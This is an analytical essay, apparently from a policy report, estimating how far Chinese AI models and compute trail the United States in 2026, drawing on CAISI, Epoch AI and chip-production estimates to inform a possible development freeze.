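How much China would give up in a freeze depends partly on how far behind its models are when the freeze begins. Estimates from 2026 put the gap at between a few weeks and about eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method.

### How to compute a calendar lag

An evaluator calculates the calendar lag by scoring both countries' models on a common scale and finding when the leader passed the follower's current score.

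Building the scale is the harder part. Companies drop old tests once their models answer nearly everything correctly, so models from different years have rarely taken the same ones. Many evaluators get around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), uses a simple version in which the chance of a correct answer is

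1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 percent. Evaluators use a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. They can then compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took both tests.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a related method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model so far and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. On 11 December 2025, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.3 points. The first American model to beat it by more than a point was OpenAI's o3, which had 146.8 points and was released on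 16 April 2025, so China was almost eight months behind. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points by then, so the capability gap was nearly nine points.

From 2023 to late 2025, Chinese models lagged behind the leading US models by an average of seven months. The lag was never shorter than four months, and it reached fourteen in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4.

The result also depends on what counts as matching a score. A second series from Epoch AI compares closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so this is a rough substitute for comparing the countries. Between January and late May 2026, the average lag was four months. But Epoch counted an open model as caught up unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had to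 outscore the closed one, the lag would be six months.

All these figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) also estimates a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. This estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

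### Estimates from the first half of 2026

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI used nine tests of hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind. It performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August.

On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. A difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so this 460-point gap multiplies them by about fourteen. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

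DeepSeek's own results show a much smaller gap. According to CAISI, they put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

The lag looked shorter when CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking it was closer to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months old. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a similar result for hacking from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

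Stanford University's 2026 AI Index seems to show a much smaller gap. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the American lead in March as 2.7 percent, the figure Qi cited in the Global Times. This figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and choose the better one.

Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points. A lead of 2.7 percent puts the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, at about 1,464, or 39 points lower. Arena's ratings work like those in chess, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that the higher-rated player wins:

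1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

Users would therefore prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

The 2.7 percent has no such meaning, because the zero on the rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the models would have 2,503 and 2,464, and the lead would fall to 1.6 percent. If it subtracted 1,000, the lead would rise to 8.4 percent. Users' choices would be the same either way. The 2.7 percent is therefore not a useful measure of the disadvantage that a freeze signed in March would have locked in. Even the 56 percent reflects only which answers users liked, and many users ask questions that either model can answer well.

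### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The estimates changed on 16 July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The news site Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", and noted that some experts in late 2022 had put it at three years or more. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual view that China was six to eight months behind.

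They had some good evidence. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, which put it third, only three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Arena's users preferred Kimi K3 to every other model for building web pages. The Decoder reports that they rated it 1,679 and Fable 5 1,631, a bigger lead than the American lead in Stanford's comparison.

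In other areas Kimi K3 was far behind. It solved about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

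The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the best American models. In 41 attempts, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the target machine, while the best American models succeeded in 20 on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5. The two institutes call these results preliminary and based on a small set of tests.

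scaling01 calculated two lags for Kimi K3 from different indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, its score fell between those of American models released 1.2 and 1.6 months earlier. scaling01 also estimated its score on Epoch's index from the results available that week. The estimate was 155.5, with a 90 percent interval of about 154 to 158, which put Kimi K3 between two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier.

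scaling01 prefers the second figure, and so do I think most people who care about general ability should, since Epoch's method gives harder tests more influence.

Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On Kimi K3* that the estimate falls exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so Kimi K3 may have been a smaller advance than the headlines suggested.

The forward-looking gap was longer. Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected users in April, and scaling01 puts its score on Epoch's index at about 161. If Chinese models kept improving at their recent rate, they would reach that score in March 2027, about eight months after Kimi K3 appeared. That rate includes whatever Chinese developers were learning from American models, so eight months is not quite how long they would take to catch up if the United States stopped.

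Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it matched an unnamed American model within 93 days, according to a new measure called the Progress Index. On the Artificial Analysis index, it scored 46 or 47, which was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. Kimi K3 had scored 57 in July, three points behind. The newer model's lower score presumably means that Artificial Analysis made its index harder in the meantime, so the two gaps are not comparable.

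The table lists the main estimates and one for GLM-5.2 from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses the Artificial Analysis index.

| Source | Chinese models | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best at each date, 2023 to late 2025 | Epoch's index | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch's index | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
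| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Nine tests in four fields | About 6 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| Clark, reporting AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tests | 4–7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Unofficial score on Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 |
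| EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Progress Index | About 3 |

### Turning points into months

A lag measured in months depends on how fast the frontier is advancing, so it can change even when the distance between the models does not. In Epoch's open-weight series, the average gap was 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11) and the average lag was four months, which suggests that the frontier was rising by two points a month.

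If American progress then doubled to four points a month and the follower kept pace, the follower would still be 8 points behind, but its lag in time would halve. The leader would have passed the follower's current score only two months earlier.

Two points a month is probably too fast, because the four-month lag comes from Epoch AI's lenient rule for matching scores. Under the stricter rule, 8 points correspond to six months, or 1.3 points a month. That is close to Epoch's separate estimate that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap corresponds to nearly seven months.

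A government that wants to know what a freeze would lock in should therefore ask how large the gap is in points, as well as how long the lag is, and what the points mean in practice. An 8-point gap might matter little to a customer-service company but a great deal to an army.

### Why the estimates disagree

GLM-5.2's measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. It was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about six months behind on CAISI's tests. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which Anthropic had released three weeks to two months earlier.

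Easy tests make the gap look smaller. On problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, GLM-5.2 scored 98 percent and Mythos Preview 95 percent, and an average of many such tests would suggest that the models are nearly equal. But on PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview 80 percent. The Artificial Analysis index has a different bias. According to scaling01, 58 percent of its weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, which makes it a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability.

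PortBench is also private, so nobody outside the testing centre has seen its questions. This makes it harder for developers to train their models to do well on the test and for the questions to leak into the training data. Epoch says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. Epoch's own estimate may therefore understate the gap.

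Kimi K3 is a partial exception. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it came second to Fable 5 on a fully private test of office work, with a rating of 1,543 against 1,574. But it took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. Most indexes ignore differences in speed and running cost, which would matter to a country with few chips.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem, because evaluators generally date models by their release and so miss the time that companies spend testing or holding back a finished model. Anthropic's employees were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release. scaling01 thinks American companies test more thoroughly for safety than Chinese ones do, and that this could add another month to the true lag.

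Counting unreleased models changes the capability gap more than the time gap. Kimi K3 was well below Mythos Preview, so including Mythos Preview barely changes the date when American models passed Kimi K3's level, but it moves the American frontier further ahead. Under a freeze, the United States would presumably keep every model it had finished, including those that no outsider had tested.

The evaluators also have their own interests. Moonshot published results for its own Kimi K3 on 35 tests, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the tests involved images or agent tasks, and none covered hacking, biology or chemistry. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it probably has a political agenda. However, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's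 published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Chow's article appeared in the South China Morning Post, whose owner, Alibaba, had just released one of the models the article credits with narrowing the gap.

### A range that a negotiator could defend

For late 2026, a negotiator could defend a calendar lag of three to eight months, with five or six as a central guess. The lower end fits GLM-5.2's result on the Artificial Analysis index and the report on Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the upper end is CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Estimates of a few weeks depend on one index or on tests the companies chose themselves. An estimate well above eight months would have to rely on American models that outsiders have not tested, or on particular skills such as advanced mathematics.

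Beijing and Washington could each find reasons to call the gap small or large. Beijing might call it small to show that it would do well in a race, or large to show how much it would lose under a freeze. Washington might call it large for the first reason, or small for the second.

Joint testing would narrow the range of estimates. The two governments could agree on a set of private questions, give every model the same computing budget, and settle in advance what counts as a match. The tests should concentrate on the abilities a freeze is meant to contain, such as AI research and hacking, because a lead in designing web pages matters much less. Companies would also have to declare when they finished each model.

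The hardest part of measuring the gap would be including unreleased American models. CAISI can download most of the leading Chinese models and test them on its own computers. China has no such access to American models, so it would have to judge a freeze without knowing how far ahead the United States was, unless Washington persuaded its companies to open their best models to inspection.

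## How far behind in chips and computing power

China is much further behind in compute than in models. Its best models trail American ones by perhaps five or six months, but the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power. A freeze would hold the models roughly where they are. Compute would then determine how many copies of them each country could run, and how quickly it could train a stronger model if the agreement collapsed.

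Chinese developers have stayed close with less compute partly because they don't have to discover everything themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Epoch guesses that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer approach the stronger model's performance with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The benefits also vary by task. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 93 percent on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97, but only 49 percent on a science test, compared with R1's 72.

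"The compute gap" can refer to the performance of a single chip, the number of chips a country makes in a year, the number installed there, or the compute its companies can rent abroad. Analysts usually measure all four in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak calculations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that this measure omits memory and software, which also affect how much useful work a chip does.

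### Performance per chip

In June 2026 David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main AI chip designer. He added in his written testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

His source is *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 article by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and found that Nvidia's lead was about fivefold and would grow to seventeenfold by the second half of 2027. The eightfold figure may reflect Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950, which has weaker published specifications than its predecessor, the Ascend 910C. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950, at 13.5 quadrillion simple calculations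 per second against 2 quadrillion, and expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times by 2027.

The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. The B300 moves 8 terabytes per second and the better version of the Ascend 950 moves 4. If the B300 costs about $40,000 and the Ascend $20,000, as Epoch assumes, the two offer the same bandwidth per dollar. When a model generates an answer, the chip must repeatedly read the model's contents from memory, so bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed. A freeze would still allow existing models to run. China's disadvantage could therefore be smaller than the headline ratio suggests for running its frozen models, and larger for training new ones.

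Huawei's chips probably lag Nvidia's by more in practice than on paper. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers got about 60 percent of an H100's performance from Huawei's 910C, compared with about 80 percent based on its specifications. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. Huawei tries to compensate by wiring more chips together. It plans systems of 8,192 chips for late 2026 and 15,488 for late 2027, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. But distant chips in such a system share connections that can get congested, so the benefit depends a lot on the task.

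The gap per chip is growing mainly because of manufacturing. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, therefore fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch expects Huawei to first come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024, with a chip due in late 2028.

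### Chips made in a year

Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, the gap in total compute is about 25 to 1.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | Under 4% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips | Under 3% of Nvidia's |
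| McGuire, high case | 2 million chips | 4–5% of Nvidia's |
| IFP, cited by Feith | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 1–2% of American output |

At 2.5 H100s to a B300, IFP's range comes to between 155,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents, so Epoch's figure is two to six times higher.

Production figures for AI chips can be confusing because some count chips and others count dies, the rectangles of circuitry that a factory prints on each silicon wafer. Huawei's current AI chips each contain two dies. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. That would make at most 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch's 1.5 million.

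To estimate output from the factory side, an analyst multiplies the number of wafers by the dies that fit on each, then by the yield (the share of dies that work), divides by two, and takes off the chips that fail during packaging. Yield is the hardest part, because SMIC keeps its figures secret and defects are much more damaging to large dies. If defects are scattered randomly, the yield is

e^(−D × A)

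where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70 percent. With the same density of defects, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

The dies in the Ascend 950 are about 400 square millimetres, and about 143 of them fit on a standard wafer. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to need at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC. At that maximum, Huawei would get 240,000 wafers and about 34 million dies a year, before any failures. The table shows how many chips would result if a fifth failed in packaging.

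| Yield on the phone chip | Yield on a 400 mm² die | Finished AI chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1.8 million |
| 70% | 35% | 4.8 million |
| 80% | 52% | 7.2 million |

The yields are assumptions, but an outsider could defend any of them, and the answer changes fourfold.

All three results are above Epoch's 1.5 million because Huawei runs out of memory before processor dies. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies, and China's memory makers have only begun to produce it in quantity. McGuire reports that SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei could produce 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM. SemiAnalysis later raised its estimate for the year to about 805,000 chips.

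Epoch therefore estimates how many chips Huawei can make from its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM by the end of 2024, before American controls on it took effect. If Huawei got 80 percent of the stockpile, it had 10.4 million stacks, of which it had used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025. Each Ascend 910C chip takes eight stacks, so the remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 350,000 chips, or 280,000 after packaging failures. If Huawei got only 70 percent, the final figure would be 150,000. Epoch then adds 150,000 chips made with memory smuggled in 2025, 320,000 of the better Ascend 950s made with Chinese or newly smuggled HBM, and 750,000 of a cheaper version that uses slower memory.

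Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become finished Ascend chips, compared with about three at TSMC. This delay adds more uncertainty, because many of the wafers SMIC starts in one year become chips in the next.

China and the United States both have AI chip suppliers besides Huawei and Nvidia. Huawei's rival Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, although it needs the same scarce wafers and memory as Huawei. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million of its own Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Those chips provide as much compute as about 1.7 million H100s, more than twice the compute of all the AI chips Huawei made in 2024 and 2025.

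The stockpiled memory should run out in 2026. Epoch expects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028. A two-year freeze starting now would cover the years when China's chip industry is most constrained, while one lasting into the 2030s would give the industry time to grow.

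### Estimates from interested parties

Many of these figures come from people who want tighter export controls. Feith urged senators in his testimony to pass six bills, most of them about keeping American technology from China. McGuire argues that the controls should remain, and IFP wants limits on distillation. The Commerce Department, which runs the controls, estimated that Huawei made 200,000 chips in 2025, the lowest of the estimates. The total was about 800,000 according to You and colleagues, who think the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. McGuire had treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates.

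Other parties gain from making Huawei look strong. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Nvidia would like to sell more chips in China, and its case for being allowed to is stronger if Huawei is about to take the market anyway. Epoch has no obvious stake in chip sales, though it agrees with McGuire that the controls explain much of Huawei's weakness. Epoch and McGuire both rely on Huawei's own specifications, which the company has good reason to make impressive.

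The estimates differ a good deal on how many chips Huawei makes, but the bias does not change the conclusion that the United States makes far more compute than China. Even McGuire's high case leaves Huawei with no more than about 5 percent of Nvidia's output, and doubling Epoch's estimate would give less than 8 percent.

### Chips installed in China

China has more compute than its own factories could supply, because it also imports chips, both legally and illegally. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about seven to one.

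Smuggling explains much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch made the estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get about 530,000. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch used a range of 10 to 80 percent for the share that authorities and reporters have found. Epoch also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000.

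Trade records give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Legal imports could increase China's computing power faster than smuggling. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, which computes about as fast as the H100 but has faster memory. McGuire warned that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. They would also more than double China's stock, which Epoch's figures imply was about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But Feith says none had arrived by April 2026, perhaps partly because Beijing wants its companies to buy from Huawei.

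Epoch's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with about 16 million in the United States and 2.2 million in China. These totals give a rough idea of how quickly each country could train a more capable model if a freeze collapsed. Suppose that training a model well beyond the frozen level takes a million H100s running for 100 days, and each country uses a quarter of its chips. The United States would finish in 25 days and China in about six months. In practice, neither country could combine chips from so many data centres, but the difference would be large even if both did so inefficiently.

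### What satellite images show

The size of the largest data centres matters because companies prefer to train a model in one place. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examine a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest data centres in China. They estimate that it has the compute of 81,000 H100 chips, about 7 percent as much as the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

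Cottier and Bye estimated how much power the buildings could use from the cooling units on their roofs. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of these units roughly indicate a building's power capacity. They left out one zone that had too little cooling for AI chips and found four buildings that could supply 286 megawatts between them. Water vapour and moving fans helped them tell which buildings were running. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each one with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened.

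The three Horinger buildings in use hold an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips. Outsiders can't see which chips are installed, so estimates of the site's compute range from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. That would be about 3 to 12 percent of the compute of Colossus 2. At least two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

### DeepSeek and domestic chips

If Chinese companies can't train their best models on Chinese chips, the Chinese government should count mainly the Nvidia chips already in China when it plans for the collapse of a freeze.

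Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but went back to Nvidia's when it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek is now making a much larger commitment to Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says the company will install at least 160,000 of the better Ascend 950s. On paper, they would equal about 81,000 H100s, the same as Horinger. They would take half of the 320,000 such chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

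DeepSeek could use such a cluster to serve customers without training its best models there. There is some evidence that training is possible too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. More use should improve Huawei's software, since developers who have no alternative will find its faults and help fix them.

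### Renting compute abroad

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing any, by renting them in Malaysia, the Gulf or even Virginia. Counts of installed chips by location or owner don't show this use, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent this way. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, if cloud companies track it, they do not tell the public or, apparently, the American government.

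The US Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says its new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. A guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China.

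The threshold is low, at about 760 H100s, or less than 1 percent of Horinger's capacity. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among linked data centres. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

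It is too early to know how much compute China will lose. The government may grant licences, suppliers may not know who their customers' customers are, and the threat of future restrictions will have little effect on an operator that already has all the chips it needs. But if the rule works, China will enter any negotiation with less compute than it had in October, and Washington will have another restriction it could offer to lift.

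### Money, electricity and construction

How these gaps change will depend on spending, and American companies are spending far more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, by the data-centre contractor Introl, reports that Goldman Sachs expected all of China's internet companies to invest a total of $70 billion in data centres that year. McGuire estimated that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, and thought the main reason was a shortage of chips to buy. Lower revenue may be another reason, since China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

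China does have an advantage in the things data centres need besides chips. It has a much larger electricity supply and cheap land, and it builds quickly. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that China can "build a hospital in a weekend", while an American data centre takes three years.

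In August the Chinese company Envision opened a campus in the same region with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, seven times that of the four buildings at Horinger. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) calls the campus China's largest AI computing park. But filling it with servers like Horinger's would take at least 560,000 H100-equivalents, nearly two thirds of what Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

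For now, China has more places to put chips than chips to fill them. Its electricity supply would help it more in a long freeze. If American companies kept buying chips faster than they could connect them to the grid, some of those chips would sit unused, while China could power whatever its factories produced. But Ascend chips do less work per unit of electricity, so China would need considerably more power to match American computing power.

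## How fast a follower catches up

A trailing state weighing a freeze has to forecast whether the gap would close if both countries kept racing, because that largely determines the share of control it can expect from a race (*r*). It also has to forecast how soon it would catch up with a leader that had stopped, because its share under a freeze (*s*) might grow after signing. The calendar lag is a poor guide to either, though people often use it for both. A follower that has been six months behind for three years is not catching up, but it might do so within a year or so if the leader stopped.

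### The gap while both countries race

China's lag has ranged from four to fourteen months on Epoch AI's index since 2023, without a clear trend. It grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly, so a single reading depends a good deal on its date.

The lead of American AI models over Chinese ones on Stanford's AI Index fell from about 9 percent in January 2024 to under 2 percent in February 2025, then grew slightly to 2.7 percent. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) uses the 2.7 percent figure to describe the two countries' models as neck and neck. People who think China is catching up often cite the index too, but the convergence it shows happened in 2024.

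CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which put the model eight months behind, supports the opposite view, that the gap is widening. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu (Z.ai), has also said that it may be, according to Epoch AI. But two months after the DeepSeek report, CAISI found Zhipu's own GLM-5.2 only six months behind, so CAISI's tests don't show the gap widening steadily either.

Some of this disagreement comes from how fast frontier AI is improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A lag of the same length therefore means a larger gap in capability now than in 2023.

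Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the slow growth of Chinese chip production, but it is much less sure about the longer run. It also warns that companies with more compute can run more copies of the best models to speed up their research, which could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same.

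### Where the follower's progress comes from

Whether China could keep its present pace depends on how much of its progress is homegrown. In their December 2026 post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, researchers who return from America and the help Chinese engineers get from American models.

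China's own research is the only source of progress that could take it past the leader. DeepSeek has invented a way to reduce the memory models need for long texts and a cheaper method of training them to reason. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst at the Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had cut the cost of attention, the calculation that relates each piece of a text to the others, by about a factor of ten. Having few chips may even have helped, because a company that can't afford a very expensive training run has to risk trying something cheaper, while a company about to pay for one has good reason to stick to proven methods.

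But companies also need compute to test ideas, and some ideas help most at large scale. Epoch AI points out that modern language models and reasoning models both came from OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies also publish many of their best methods, which American companies can adopt. If both sides become twice as efficient, the side with ten times as much compute keeps its tenfold advantage.

Copying published work has been quicker. Often a follower benefits most from learning that a method works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ computing operations to train its own, R1, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

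A company that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could simply copy other companies' results.

Hiring probably helps the leader more than the follower. Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs, but OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after Epoch AI's adjustment for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

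Distillation is the best explanation for how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute have stayed so close behind them. It takes little data; for example, developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens (word fragments). MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

Osmonbekov reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of buying subscriptions in bulk for this purpose, and that Beijing called the charge groundless. Better evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, described in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026). The review found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. The documents show that the practice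 is common, but not how far behind China would be without it.

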